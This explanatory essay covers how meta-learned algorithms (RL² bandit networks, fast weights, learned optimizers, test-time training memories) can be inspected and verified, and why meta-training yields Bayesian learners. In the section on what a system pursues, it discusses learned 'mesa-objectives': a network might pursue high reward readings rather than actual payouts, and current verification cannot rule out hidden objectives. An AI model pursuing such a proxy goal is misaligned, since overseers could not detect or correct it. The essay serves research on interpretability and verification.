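# Inspecting and verifying the learning algorithms that meta-learning discovers

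## What meta-learning is and what there is to inspect

Meta-learning trains a system on many tasks so that it becomes better at learning new ones, whereas ordinary machine learning trains a system to do something specific, such as recognise faces or play chess. The procedure that a meta-learned system uses to learn is itself a product of training. No person wrote it, so anyone who wants to know what it is has to examine the trained system.

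The outer loop of meta-learning is the slow training that shapes the learning algorithm, usually over thousands of tasks or more. The inner loop is the fast learning that this algorithm carries out on a single task. A lifetime is one run of the inner loop, from the learner's initial state to its reset. The meta-training distribution is the range of tasks on which the outer loop trains the learner.

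### A network that learns to play slot machines

A two-armed bandit is a pair of slot machines with unknown payout rates. A player with a limited number of pulls has to use some of them to find out which machine pays more and the rest to play that machine. In 2016, two groups concurrently trained recurrent networks to solve this kind of problem by reinforcement learning, which is learning from rewards. Their shared design is called RL² because a slow reinforcement learning algorithm produces a fast one.

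The two-armed version comes from *Learning to Reinforcement Learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016). For each new bandit, the researchers drew the two payout probabilities independently and uniformly between 0 and 1 and held them constant for 100 pulls. They used an LSTM, a recurrent network whose internal state carries information from one step to the next, with 48 hidden units. At every step, the network received its last choice, the resulting reward and the pull number, and output a probability of choosing each arm. The outer loop adjusted the network's weights over 20,000 bandits to increase the total reward, and the internal state was reset for each bandit. The researchers then set the learning rate to zero and tested the network on 300 new bandits.

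With its weights frozen, the network still learned which arm to prefer. It lost less reward to bad pulls than Thompson sampling and UCB, two standard hand-designed bandit algorithms, but more than the Gittins index, which is Bayes-optimal here, meaning it has the best expected result given how the payout rates were drawn. These scores average the best five of 100 random settings of the training procedure, picked on half of the test bandits and scored on the other half, so they show what the method can produce rather than its typical result. When Wang and colleagues removed the reward from the network's inputs, it played at chance level, which shows that its learning depended on the rewards of the current lifetime.

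They also trained networks on bandits whose two payout rates always summed to one, so that pulling either arm gives information about both. These networks did better than the original ones on linked arms and worse on independent arms. The architecture and the outer loop's algorithm were the same for both, so the learned algorithms differed because of the meta-training distributions. Reading the outer loop's code therefore doesn't show what the inner loop does.

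The outer loop does not always find the best algorithm the network could hold. In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) used reinforcement learning to train a network on bandit problems. In their hardest setting, with 50 arms and 500 pulls, the network collected 438.9 units of reward on average, against 463.7 for the Gittins index. The same architecture reached the Gittins level when they trained it to imitate recorded Gittins play, so it could hold a better algorithm than the one reinforcement learning had found.

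### The general form

Any learner of this type has three parts, which Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, write as follows:

- a state-transition function, sₜ = g(xₜ, sₜ₋₁), which turns the latest input and the previous state into a new state;
- an output function, yₜ = f(xₜ, sₜ₋₁), which turns the same two things into a prediction or an action;
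- a fixed initial state, s₀.

The outer loop sets the weights inside g and f. Once the weights stop changing, the three parts together define a state machine, which is the learning algorithm.

A person could write such a machine for the bandit by hand. Its state needs only four numbers, which count how often each arm has paid and how often it has failed, starting at (0, 0, 0, 0). If the left arm pays, the state becomes (1, 0, 0, 0); if the right arm then fails, it becomes (1, 0, 0, 1). The output function uses the four counts to pick an arm. These counts are a sufficient statistic, a summary of the past that keeps everything relevant to the task. The trained LSTM also has a transition function, an output function and an initial state, but its state is 96 unlabeled numbers (48 in each of two internal vectors).

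A trained network can also differ from the smallest machine that makes the same predictions. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (2019) describes the smallest machine that predicts a coin of unknown bias. Its states form a lattice, in which heads-then-tails and tails-then-heads lead to the same state because the order of the tosses doesn't matter. A network trained only to predict need not merge the states it reaches after these two sequences, as long as it makes the same predictions from both. If an input and a state never occurred together in training, the network's next state depends on how well it generalises.

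### The forms a discovered algorithm can take

In RL², the algorithm runs in the network's activations. Other designs put it elsewhere, and what an inspector can examine depends largely on where it is.

| Form | Fixed after the outer loop | Changes during a lifetime | What an inspector can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | All weights of the network | The internal state | Every weight and activation, without labels |
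| Fast weights and plasticity rules | Slow weights and the constants of the rule | Fast weights and activations | The formula for each weight change, and the changes themselves |
| Learned optimizer | The optimizer's own weights | The parameters of the network it trains, and the optimizer's memory | Gradient in and update out, with a neural network in between |
| Learned training targets | The network that sets the targets | The agent's parameters and predictions | Rewards, targets and behaviour; some predictions have no preset meaning |
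| Readable formula or code | The text of the rule | The parameters of the network it trains, and any running averages | The whole rule, but not its effect over a long run |

Fast weights are connections that go on changing during a lifetime, while the slow weights stay as the outer loop left them. (Test-time training, by contrast, typically updates the slow weights themselves, as *Enabling Robust In-Context Memory and Rapid Task Adaptation in Transformers* (2025) points out.) A plasticity rule governs the changes, and since *Differentiable plasticity* (2018) the outer loop has been able to tune how plastic each connection is. A recent example is the family of networks that Levine, van Dijk and Kay (2026), in *AutoHebb*, trained on tasks such as inferring a ranking of eight items from comparisons of neighbours. After each answer a small control network takes in the main network's activity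 and a right-or-wrong signal, and puts out one number, m. Each fast weight P then changes by the rule

P(t+1) = λ·P(t) + η·m·(activity after the connection)·(activity before it),

where λ is a decay rate and η a learning rate. At the start of a lifetime every P is zero. An inspector can thus account exactly for every change in every connection, and most of the mystery moves into m, which a network computes. Levine and colleagues restricted the fast weights to specific layers partly to make analysis easier, and they did manage to restate trained networks as explicit algorithms.

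With a learned optimizer, a lifetime is one training run of another network. The usual historical reference is *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent* (2016), which replaces the hand-written update rule with a recurrent network. This network takes in a gradient (the direction in which a parameter most increases the error), outputs the step that the parameter should take, and keeps a hidden state, so the three-part form applies again. One large network for all parameters at once would be impractical, so the common solution, which *Investigation into the Training Dynamics of Learned Optimizers* (2023) describes, is to run a small network separately on each parameter, with the same weights everywhere. An inspector then has only one small function to study, although thousands of copies of it affect each other through the network being trained.

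Learned optimizers have seen little practical use because they took a lot of compute to produce and often failed outside their meta-training distribution. This may be changing. The optimizer in *Celo2* (2026) took 4.5 GPU-hours to meta-train and then trained a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, a task about a million times larger than those the outer loop had used. This generalization is useful, but it also means that nearly all of the conditions the optimizer works in are outside the range in which the outer loop selected it.

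A rule can also set the agent's targets and leave the parameter updates to an ordinary optimizer. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) introduced a rule that determines both what an agent predicts and how it learns from the predictions. *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025) presents DiscoRL, a system that does this at a larger scale. A "meta-network" defines the loss (the quantity that each agent's training reduces) for a large population of agents in different environments, and the outer loop adjusts the meta-network according to how well the agents do. The agents also make predictions to which no human assigned a meaning, so an inspector has to work out what the agents are predicting.

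Learning rules written as readable code seem the easiest to inspect. Lion is a short optimizer that Chen and colleagues found by searching through programs, and *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) commends it as easier to analyse than a large optimizer network. In *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026), language models propose whole update rules as executable code, and an evolutionary process selects among them. In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) rated the interpretability of neural network rules as bad, that of formulas fitted to such networks as medium, and that of rules written by a language model as good, though these are their own subjective ratings. Neural networks ranked first on scalability because only they coped with many inputs and long training runs, so the rules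 people most want to use may be the hardest to read.

### How it learns, what it has learned, what it pursues

*AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019) proposed "AI-generating algorithms" as a possible route to general AI. These would use automated search to design network architectures, learning algorithms and training environments. Clune thought the result would likely be a machine "whose inner workings we do not understand". If so, people would need to ask several different questions about it.

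One thing to inspect is how the system learns. In the bandit, the transition function determines this, including how far one lost pull shifts the network's preference. Wang and colleagues studied it through the network's behaviour, using bandits whose payout rates drifted slowly in some episodes and quickly in others. They fitted a textbook rule to the network's choices, in which an estimate moves a set fraction of the way towards each new reward. The best-fitting fraction was higher in the fast-changing episodes, so the network was adjusting its own learning rate. The fit improved further when they allowed for some unexplained choices, which suggests that the network was not running exactly the textbook rule.

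The current state can be inspected for what the system has learned so far, such as whether an LSTM's state holds an estimate of each arm after 30 pulls. Alver and Precup (2021), in *What Is Going On Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, studied a bandit with only two versions, in which either the left arm or the right arm always gives a reward. They compared an RL² agent with an agent whose memory they wiped after every pull, but which they told the version from the second pull on. Both learned to guess once and then choose the rewarding arm, averaging 9.5 rewards in ten pulls. Alver and Precup conclude that the RL² agent's state carries a belief about which version it faces. This is hard to doubt for such a small task, but equal behaviour shows only that the agent has the information, not how it is stored, which can vary a good deal. Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025), in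 *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, found that RL² agents can play optimally while their internal states match the optimal beliefs less closely than those of agents that also learn to predict what comes next.

What the system pursues is a separate question, and *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) provides the terms for it. The base objective is the criterion the outer loop uses to select among possible systems. For the bandit network, it is total reward over 100 pulls. The learned objective, which Hubinger and colleagues call the "mesa-objective", is the criterion the resulting system uses to select among its own possible outputs. By their definition, a system has a learned objective only if it is an optimizer, meaning that it searches internally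 for options that score well on some objective represented inside it. A network that had merely stored a good choice for every set of counts could play bandits perfectly without one. They also define a behavioural objective as the goal an ideal observer would infer from behaviour alone, but even a bottle cap has one in this sense. They say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to have coherent goals, so their definition of a learned objective is best treated as provisional.

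Good play on the bandit task does not show whether a network has learned an objective, or which one. In training, the reward that the network receives as an input equals the reward that the outer loop counts. A network whose learned objective is high readings on that input, one whose learned objective is actual payouts, and one that follows stored habits could therefore all behave the same way on all 300 test bandits. Knowing the learning rate or the estimate of each arm would not distinguish them either. Whether larger systems acquire learned objectives, and which ones, is a separate dispute.

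The form of the algorithm also affects where to look. The learning algorithm and the agent are one network in RL² but separate networks in DiscoRL. Even a full account of DiscoRL's meta-network would therefore not show what a particular agent, trained by it in a particular environment, had learned to pursue.

### Explaining a mechanism and verifying a property

An explanation describes how the network works, for example that it keeps a running count for each arm. Verifying a property, such as "after any possible history, the network gives each arm at least a one per cent chance of being chosen", means establishing that it holds for every case in a stated class.

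Testing cannot cover every possible history. Each pull has four possible results (two arms, each paying or not), so there are 4¹⁰⁰ different histories of 100 pulls, roughly a 1 followed by 60 zeros. The test on 300 bandits sampled 300 of them. A machine that kept only the four counts could be in just under 4.6 million different states within 100 pulls, and a computer can check them all. A good explanation can therefore make verification feasible, but only if it is exact, because a proof about the counts does not carry over to an LSTM whose state matches them only approximately.

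We can also verify some properties of a training run without understanding the learned rule that proposes its updates. A safeguard can guarantee these properties by replacing any learned update that fails a test with a trusted one.

Hubinger and colleagues treat interpretability and verification as separate fields for similar reasons. They want interpretability to provide a way to determine whether a system is optimizing and what for. They describe verification tools as mostly checking relations between inputs and outputs, such as whether a classifier's answer stays the same after a small change to an image, though some can in principle check any statement about a network's activations. The obstacle they name is that optimization had no formal specification in 2019. Without one, a verifier cannot take "this network is not pursuing an objective of its own" as input.

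## Where a learner keeps what it learns during its lifetime

Two copies of the trained bandit network, with identical weights and the same initial state, each play a different bandit. The left machine gives a reward on most pulls for copy A, and the right machine does for copy B. After 50 pulls, A mostly chooses left and B mostly chooses right. Their weights are still identical, so the difference in their choices must come from the 96 numbers of internal state that each copy carries from pull to pull.

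A full copy of the weights therefore specifies the learning algorithm but does not show what the network has learned during its lifetime. Someone with the weights can compute what the network would do after any given history. To predict what it will do after a thousand steps, they also need the actual history or the state it produced.

The same gap exists in much larger systems. Jiang, Chebotar and colleagues (2026), in *RoboTTT*, trained a robot policy that rewrites some of its weights as it watches and acts. They gave it the same instruction, "assemble circuit", for every circuit, along with a video of a person building one particular layout that was absent from its training. The robot built that layout in 6 of 10 trials. A comparison policy with a simpler recurrent memory saw the videos too and completed none. Only the video identified the target, so an inspector with the trained weights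 and the instruction could not have predicted which circuit the robot would try to build. In the everyday sense of the word, the robot's goal was part of what it had learned during its lifetime. (This is weaker than a learned objective as Hubinger and colleagues define it, since nothing here shows that the policy searches for ways to reach the goal.)

The evidence is also short-lived. RoboTTT starts each run from the same learned initial values, and Wang and colleagues reset their network's state for every new bandit. An inspector who examines either system between lifetimes will find only its starting state, with no record of what it learned during earlier lifetimes.

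### Recurrent states, stored contexts and fast weights

*Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes any sequence-processing layer by its initial state, update rule and output rule, which is nearly the three-part form given earlier. The main types of storage differ in their initial state and update rule.

| Storage | State at the start | Change on each new input | Size |
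|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent state | A fixed vector | s′ = σ(A·s + B·x) | Fixed |
| A transformer's stored context | An empty list | Append a key k and a value v | Grows with each input |
| Hebbian fast weights | Usually zero | F′ = (1 − λ)·F + γ·(activity after)·(activity before) | Fixed |
| Test-time training layer | Learned weights W₀ | W′ = W − η∇L(f_W(k), v) | Fixed |

In the first row, x is the input, A and B are slow weights, and σ is a function applied to each number. An LSTM's update is more complicated. A recurrent network has to compress its whole history into a single state vector. An inspector therefore has few numbers to examine, but none of them corresponds to a particular event.

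A transformer, the architecture behind most language models, keeps its history in a list. For each token (a word or part of one), a layer multiplies the token's vector by three learned matrices to get a key, a value and a query. It stores the value as content, with the key as its address. The layer compares each new query with all the keys and returns an average of the values, weighted by how well their keys match. An inspector can find the entry for any token, although in deeper layers that entry may also carry information from earlier tokens. Researchers have found something like gradient descent operating on this stored context in some trained transformers.

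Fast weights store the history in connection strengths. In a fast-weight programmer, a network with slow weights writes the weights of another network as the input arrives. *Titans* (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2025) traces this idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work of 1992. The simplest way to write the weights is Hebbian. Like the rule in AutoHebb, it adds the product of the activities at the two ends of each connection to that connection's weight. If those activities are a key and a value, presenting the key again later retrieves the value. Linear attention, a simplified form of the transformer's attention, works this way, so *Double-Take* (2026) counts it as a fast-weight memory.

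A Hebbian write adds each new value to the old one, which gives the wrong result when the correct value changes. If a single connection stores the value 3 under the key 1 and the correct value becomes 5, the write leaves 3 + 5 = 8. The delta rule, which dates from 1960, first subtracts what the memory currently returns for that key, which leaves 3 + (5 − 3) = 5. Another remedy is to let old entries fade. In *Short-Term Plasticity Neurons Learning to Learn and Forget*, Garcia Rodriguez, Guo and Moraitis (2022) made each connection the sum of a slow weight and a Hebbian fast weight, and had the outer loop learn a separate learning rate γ and forgetting rate λ for each connection. If λ is 0.1 and no new activity arrives, a stored association shrinks to about 12 per cent of its size in 20 steps. An inspector can read these rates from a copy of the trained weights, which shows how quickly each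 connection forgets but not what it currently holds.

### One step of test-time training

In a test-time training layer, the memory is itself a small model, f_W, which may be a single matrix or a network with several layers. The layer trains this model on the sequence while the sequence arrives. (Unlike the test-time training mentioned earlier, which updates the slow weights, this kind changes only the fast weights W.) Each write is one step of gradient descent,

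W′ = W − η∇L(f_W(k), v),

where the key k is the model's input, the value v is the output it should give, L is a loss that measures the gap between the two, and η is a learning rate. To read the memory, the layer puts a query q through the updated model and takes f_W′(q) as its output.

For example, let W = (0.5, 0) and f_W(k) = W·k, and let L be the squared error. A token arrives with k = (1, 2) and v = 3.

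- The memory returns 0.5 × 1 + 0 × 2 = 0.5, which is 2.5 too low, so the loss is 6.25.
- The gradient is 2 × (0.5 − 3) × (1, 2) = (−5, −10).
- With η = 0.05, the new weights are (0.5 + 0.25, 0 + 0.5) = (0.75, 0.5).
- For the same key the memory now returns 1.75, so this step has removed half of the error.

The write also changes the memory's answers to queries other than this token's key. The query (1, 0) returned 0.5 before and returns 0.75 now, while the query (2, −1), which is orthogonal to the key, returns 1 both times. The new weights are enough to predict what the memory will return from now on. But nobody could recover the token from them, even knowing the old weights, because a token with k = (0.5, 1) and v = 5.25 would have produced exactly the same W′.

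Loo, Tumma and colleagues (2026) note in *ParaTTT* that this update is again the delta rule when f_W is linear and L is the squared error. Deeper memories also learn which features to store. The inner loop does learn, as measured by its own loss. In a network of 125 million parameters, Sun and colleagues found that one step lowered the loss on the current token, and that the loss after the update kept falling as the sequence went on.

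### Who chooses the inner loss

People write L in a test-time training layer, but the outer loop trains the matrices that produce the keys, values and queries. These matrices are slow weights, trained on the overall task, such as predicting the next word. Sun and colleagues therefore describe the outer loop as selecting one learning task from a family of possible ones. Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) stress in *Universal Test-Time Training* that the two loops optimise different quantities. The inner loop reduces the mismatch between keys and values, while the outer loop improves the resulting task performance.

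A recurrent meta-learner such as RL² has no hand-written inner loss. The outer loop shapes its transition function directly. That function's updates might reduce some quantity, which an inspector would have to identify, or they might not reduce anything in particular. An inspector cannot tell from the task which kind of learner a system is, because *METTA* (2026) uses test-time training memory for meta-reinforcement learning, the setting in which RL² was developed.

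Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, found that a written loss explains surprisingly little, though it looks like a large advantage for an inspector. They retrained several models from scratch with the sign of the inner update flipped, so that every write made the memory's loss worse. A language model's perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) improved slightly, from 16.43 to 16.19. An image classifier's accuracy rose from 79.3 to 79.6 per cent, and a model that renders scenes from new viewpoints got very slightly worse. Replacing the queries with keys also made almost no difference. When they gave trained models extra inner steps, the inner loss fell but task performance declined.

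The loss these models use, L = −f_W(k)·v, helps explain the first of these results. Climbing this loss with the value v is the same as descending it with the value −v, so the outer loop only has to learn to produce values with the opposite sign. Liu and colleagues also prove that if the memory's last layer is linear and has no bias term, the memory's output takes the form of a linear attention operator, in which the outer loop has learned what serves as the key and the value.

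They conclude that these layers do not memorise at test time. That seems too strong, because linear attention itself stores keys and values, and because, as they point out, extra steps at test time put a model in conditions that its training never covered. The experiments do show that an inspector should not assume that the layer's purpose is to improve L, since the retrained layers do the same job while making L worse.

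### What the larger memories hold

Recent designs have made these memories much larger and their updates more complex. In *Fast-weight Product Key Memory* (2026), slow weights are meant to store mainly general knowledge from the training corpus, while fast weights store the details of the current input.

Titans treats the gradient of the memory's loss as a measure of surprise, on the reasoning that people remember unexpected events better. Its memory M changes by

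M′ = M + S′, where S′ = η·S − θ·∇L(M),

so that S carries some of the recent surprise forward and the tokens after a surprising one also leave a mark. The network computes η and θ from the current input, and a further term lets old content decay. Behrouz and colleagues report that Titans can find a planted fact in more than two million tokens of text. Two Titans memories with the same M can still diverge on identical inputs if their S differs, so an inspector needs both.

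*Test-Time Training Done Right* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2025) introduces LaCT, which can have a larger state because it updates its fast weights less often. Earlier systems typically updated theirs every 16 or 64 tokens, which left graphics processors mostly idle. LaCT sums the gradients over a chunk of between 2,048 and a million tokens, then updates the weights once. This made it practical to have a state about 40 per cent as large as the model's parameters, compared with 0.1 to 5 per cent before. People can also add fast weights to an existing language model, as *Select-TTT* (2026) does with Qwen3-4B.

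A model with a large state may make little use of it. Cai and colleagues built a successor to LaCT in which all layers share one memory, and measured how much the prediction loss rose when they froze writes to that memory. In a language model of 124 million parameters, it rose by only 0.008 nats per token, compared with a typical loss of around 3. The model also has ordinary attention over the latest 4,096 tokens, which presumably accounts for most of its ability to predict the next one. Average loss is therefore a poor guide to what a memory holds. A single retained fact could determine what an agent does while barely changing the loss.

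Asking about particular facts is a better test. In *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models*, Kim and Kothari (2026) trained models on a simulated text adventure with questions such as where an object is now. At least 4,096 tokens and 16 other changes to the simulated world separated each question from the relevant event. They asked each question in a temporary branch of the run, which they then discarded, so the question never entered the main memory. On a separate test that hides simple facts in long texts, a LaCT model with this training answered 31.1 per cent of questions correctly, against 25.6 per cent for one trained on the adventure text alone. Both models used the same update rule, so the difference came from their slow weights. Kim and Kothari can't say how much of the gain comes from better retention, because the training also gave the model practice at answering questions.

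A memory can hold information about how to act. Jiang and colleagues trained their robot policy on runs in which a person had stepped in to correct its mistakes. Task scores rose by 36 per cent when the mistakes were written into the fast weights and the corrections were used as targets. Ordinary training on the corrections alone raised scores by an average of 13 per cent across this policy and the comparison policy. Most of the extra gain seemed to come from recovering after errors, as when the robot missed a screw, raised its arm and tried again.

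### Logging, replaying, resetting and editing

The most direct way to inspect the state is to save it as it changes. For the bandit network, that is 96 numbers per pull, or 9,600 over a lifetime. At LaCT's ratio, a model with a billion parameters has 400 million fast weights, or 0.8 gigabytes at two bytes each. Saving them after every chunk of 2,048 tokens would produce about 390 gigabytes over a million tokens. Restarting the learner where it was would also require the inner optimizer's running totals and the attention layers' stored context, which Cai and colleagues count as part of the state.

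Saving the history and recomputing the state when someone needs it takes much less storage than saving the state itself. A million tokens of text fit in a few megabytes, though a robot's camera images take far more. Each replay takes computing time, and the inspector needs a new replay for each variation, such as leaving out one event to see what changes. But the inspector can use replay to trace a behaviour to the event that caused it, which is not possible with a saved state.

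Replay has to follow the original computation closely, and departures from it can be easy to miss. A deep memory that updates in blocks calculates every gradient in a block from the weights at the start of that block, so moving the block boundaries changes the result. ParaTTT approximates the token-by-token update when it reads a long input at once, but applies it exactly when it generates text. Feeding a recorded conversation back in as one long input would therefore produce slightly different fast weights from those the model had during the conversation.

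Resetting the fast weights takes almost no computation, but it erases everything they have learned, useful or not, along with the evidence of it. An inspector can learn more by running the same query through the current state and the initial one, then subtracting the initial output from the current one. *Test-Time Training as Residual Memory for Robot Policies* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds this subtraction into its policies to isolate what the current episode has written. In the small example above, the difference for the query (1, 0) is 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25. Such a difference may matter little for behaviour. In the paper's test of robot memory, the policy succeeded 18.4 per cent of the time without any memory. Adding an ordinary test-time training memory raised this to 21.9 per cent or lowered it to 17.5 per cent, depending on how the memory was connected.

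Editing is the hardest of these. Deleting an entry from a transformer's stored context is simple, but later entries may already contain information from it. In a test-time training layer, an inspector who knows the right key can take another gradient step towards a new value, but this also changes the answer to every query that is not at right angles to the key. When layers share a memory, an edit aimed at one layer's writes can have its main effect in another layer. Cai and colleagues blocked single routes in a view-rendering model and found that cutting off layer 3 from what layer 8 had written reduced image quality the most, by 0.69 decibels, while cutting off a layer from its own writes reduced it by at most 0.06.

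Cruder edits can be made without knowing what the weights mean. In *Fast Spatial Memory with Elastic Test-Time Training*, Ma, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that LaCT's fast weights drift over successive chunks. After each write, they pull the weights back towards a running average of past values, pulling hardest on the weights they estimate to be most important. With four chunks, this raised the quality of rendered scenes from 26.9 to 30.0 decibels. The method keeps the memory stable, but it does not let an inspector find and change one particular thing the learner has learned.

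## Theory: why meta-training should produce Bayesian learners

A saved copy of a learner's state is easier to interpret if you know what it should contain. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, by Pedro Ortega and colleagues at DeepMind, gives a theoretical account of this for memory-based meta-learners. It argues that a network that fully succeeds at meta-training must make the same predictions as an ideal Bayesian reasoner who knows the distribution of tasks.

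### The argument for prediction

Suppose that a network has to predict each toss of a coin with unknown bias. The outer loop repeats four steps:

- reset the network's memory to a fixed initial state;
- draw a task θ (here, the coin's bias) from a prior distribution P(θ);
- draw a sequence of tosses x from P(x|θ);
- adjust the weights to reduce the log-loss, −log π(x), where π(x) is the product of the probabilities that the network gave to each toss in turn.

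The network sees the tosses but never θ. Over many sequences, the average loss estimates

L(π) = Σ_θ P(θ) Σ_x P(x|θ)·[−log π(x)].

Since π(x) does not depend on θ, we can sum over the tasks first:

L(π) = −Σ_x P(x) log π(x), where P(x) = Σ_θ P(θ)·P(x|θ).

P(x) is the mixture distribution, the probability of seeing x when nobody reveals the task. (For a continuous quantity such as a coin's bias, an integral replaces the sum over θ.) The loss then splits into two parts:

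L(π) = −Σ_x P(x) log P(x) + Σ_x P(x) log[P(x)/π(x)].

The first part does not depend on the network. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between P and π, which is never negative because log z ≤ z − 1 for every positive z, with equality only at z = 1. Therefore Σ P·log(π/P) ≤ Σ (π − P) ≤ 0, and the divergence is zero only if π equals P for every sequence. The mixture is therefore the only predictor with the lowest possible loss.

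The mixture looks like a fixed average, but its predictions adapt. Dividing the probability of the first t observations by that of the first t − 1 gives

P(xₜ | past) = Σ_θ P(θ | past)·P(xₜ | θ, past), where P(θ | past) ∝ P(θ)·P(past | θ).

This is the posterior predictive distribution. It averages the predictions for all the tasks, weighting each task by its probability given the evidence so far, as computed by Bayes' rule. A network that reaches the minimum must therefore behave as if it updated beliefs about the task, although nobody programmed Bayes' rule into it.

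A learner that predicts with the Bayesian mixture P must also learn quickly. If the true task is θ*, then P(x) is at least P(θ*)·P(x|θ*), so the mixture's total log-loss exceeds that of a predictor given the task by at most −log P(θ*). With 1,000 equally likely tasks, the excess is at most about 10 bits over a lifetime of any length.

### Seven heads in ten tosses

Let the prior be uniform, so that every bias between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The probability of one particular sequence with h heads and t tails is

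∫₀¹ θʰ(1 − θ)ᵗ dθ = h!·t!/(h + t + 1)!

For a given order of seven heads and three tails, this comes to 1/1,320. For the same ten tosses followed by another head, it is 1/1,980. The predicted chance of heads on the eleventh toss is the second number divided by the first, 1,320/1,980 = 8/12, or about 0.667. In general, the prediction is (heads + 1)/(tosses + 2).

The training data contain the same ratio. Among a million sequences of eleven tosses, about 758 begin with that exact order of seven heads and three tails, and about 505 of these continue with heads. The coins behind the 758 sequences have different biases, but the network cannot tell them apart, so its best prediction is the overall frequency, two thirds. Ortega and colleagues call such data "Bayes-filtered" because the sampling procedure has already averaged over tasks, and the network only has to fit the result.

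### From prediction to action

Action is harder than prediction because an agent's choices affect what it finds out. Ortega and colleagues give two versions of the argument. One requires an expert for each training task who knows the task and acts optimally. The network learns to predict the expert's action by minimising log-loss, while its own actions determine what happens next. The prediction argument then applies with one correction. The agent chose its past actions without knowing the task, so only their results count as evidence about the task. The result is Thompson sampling, in which the agent takes each action with the probability that the expert would choose it.

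The other version uses rewards and needs no expert. It defines the value of an action after a history h as

Q(h, a) = E[reward now + the highest value available afterwards],

where the expectation is over tasks, weighted by their probability given h. The values are zero at the end of the lifetime, and one can work backwards from there. The Bayes-optimal agent always takes the action with the highest value. Information has no separate term in this formula, but it can raise the second part.

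For example, suppose that the left machine is known to pay 55 per cent of the time, while the right machine's payout rate is uniform between 0 and 1. With one pull remaining, the agent should choose left, for an expected 0.55 instead of 0.5. With two pulls remaining, choosing left twice gives 1.1. Trying right first gives 0.5 on average. After a win, the right machine's expected rate rises to 2/3, so the agent chooses right again. After a loss, it falls to 1/3, so the agent switches to left. The total is 0.5 + ½·(2/3) + ½·0.55 ≈ 1.108, so exploring is slightly better. A Thompson sampler would try the right machine first 45 per cent of the time in both cases, because that is the chance that its rate exceeds 0.55, even though information gained on the last pull is useless.

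The optimal policy can also involve no learning. *Learning Not to Learn* (2020) derives the Bayes-optimal behaviour for a two-armed bandit and finds that, for some lifetimes and levels of uncertainty, the best policy is a hard-coded choice of the safe arm. Agents trained with RL² likewise learned in some conditions and used a hard-coded choice in others. A lack of learning in a meta-trained network is therefore not necessarily a fault.

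Calculating the optimum is rarely possible in larger environments. *VariBAD* (2019) calls exact planning over beliefs intractable for all but the smallest tasks. Meta-training avoids this calculation, but without it the inspector has no optimum to compare the network with.

### What the argument assumes

The derivation concerns the predictor with the lowest loss. A real network matches it only if the network can represent that predictor, training finds it, and the tasks come from the meta-training distribution.

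Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023) prove in *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* that a model without memory, however large, cannot in general approach the Bayesian mixture. If coin biases are uniformly distributed, such a model can do no better than give heads a probability of 0.5 on every toss. On a coin that lands heads 90 per cent of the time, its log loss stays at 1 bit per toss, while that of a learner with memory approaches 0.47 bits.

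Without memory, agents also stop exploring. Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, trained a language model on three-armed bandits with no bonus for exploring. On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is play by an agent that knows the best arm, it scored 0.70 with a memory of 1,024 tokens and −0.05 with 32. The score also fell to about zero when the payout rates changed, on average, after every episode, which left almost nothing useful to remember. However, bandit agents trained to value only the current episode's reward still explored, which Rentschler and Roberts attribute to an effect like Thompson sampling. Exploration alone is therefore not evidence that an agent plans ahead.

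Training may also stop short of the optimum, as it did on Duan and colleagues' 50-armed bandits. This is a particular risk when exploring means giving up immediate reward. *First-Explore, then Exploit* (2023) reports that standard methods, which train on total reward, fail even on some bandits of this kind. Presumably the agent stops exploring before it has learned to use what it finds.

A network that misses the optimum may still behave like a Bayesian learner, but with a different prior. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to infer linear functions from up to 16 noisy examples, with the functions always drawn from a fixed set. With up to about 64 functions in the set, the networks matched the Bayesian predictor for that set and did badly on new functions. With many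 more, they came close to the optimal predictor for all linear functions. This helped them on new functions, but their training loss was higher than the Bayesian predictor for the training set would have had. Above a threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ functions, more training data brought the networks closer to the broader prior over all linear functions.

The prior a network follows also depends on the amount of training, so it can't be determined from the list of training tasks alone. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, found that networks trained on 32 functions first approached the broad prior and later moved towards the narrow one.

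### A learner with the wrong prior

The remaining assumption is that the tasks a learner meets come from the distribution it trained on. Suppose that one network trains on coins with uniformly distributed biases and another on only two kinds of coin, with a 20 or 80 per cent chance of heads, each equally common. Both train perfectly. Each then receives a fair coin, which gives the following results:

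| Tosses so far | Chance of heads predicted after training on all biases | Chance of heads predicted after training on 0.2 and 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 heads in 10 | 0.667 | 0.798 |
| 52 heads in 100 | 0.520 | 0.798 |
| 502 heads in 1,000 | 0.502 | 0.798 |

For the second network, each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 80 per cent coin by four, and each tail divides them by four. Every row has four more heads than tails, so the odds are always 4⁴ = 256 to 1. The network applies Bayes' rule without error, but its prior gave the fair coin zero probability, and no amount of evidence can raise that. Once the counts of heads and tails differ by more than a few, its predictions stay close to 0.2 or 0.8 and its log loss averages about 1.32 bits per toss, which is worse than the 1 bit it would get by always predicting 0.5.

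The first network has to store the numbers of heads and tails, while the second has to store only the difference between them. Researchers therefore have to derive the sufficient statistic from the meta-training distribution before looking for it in a network's state.

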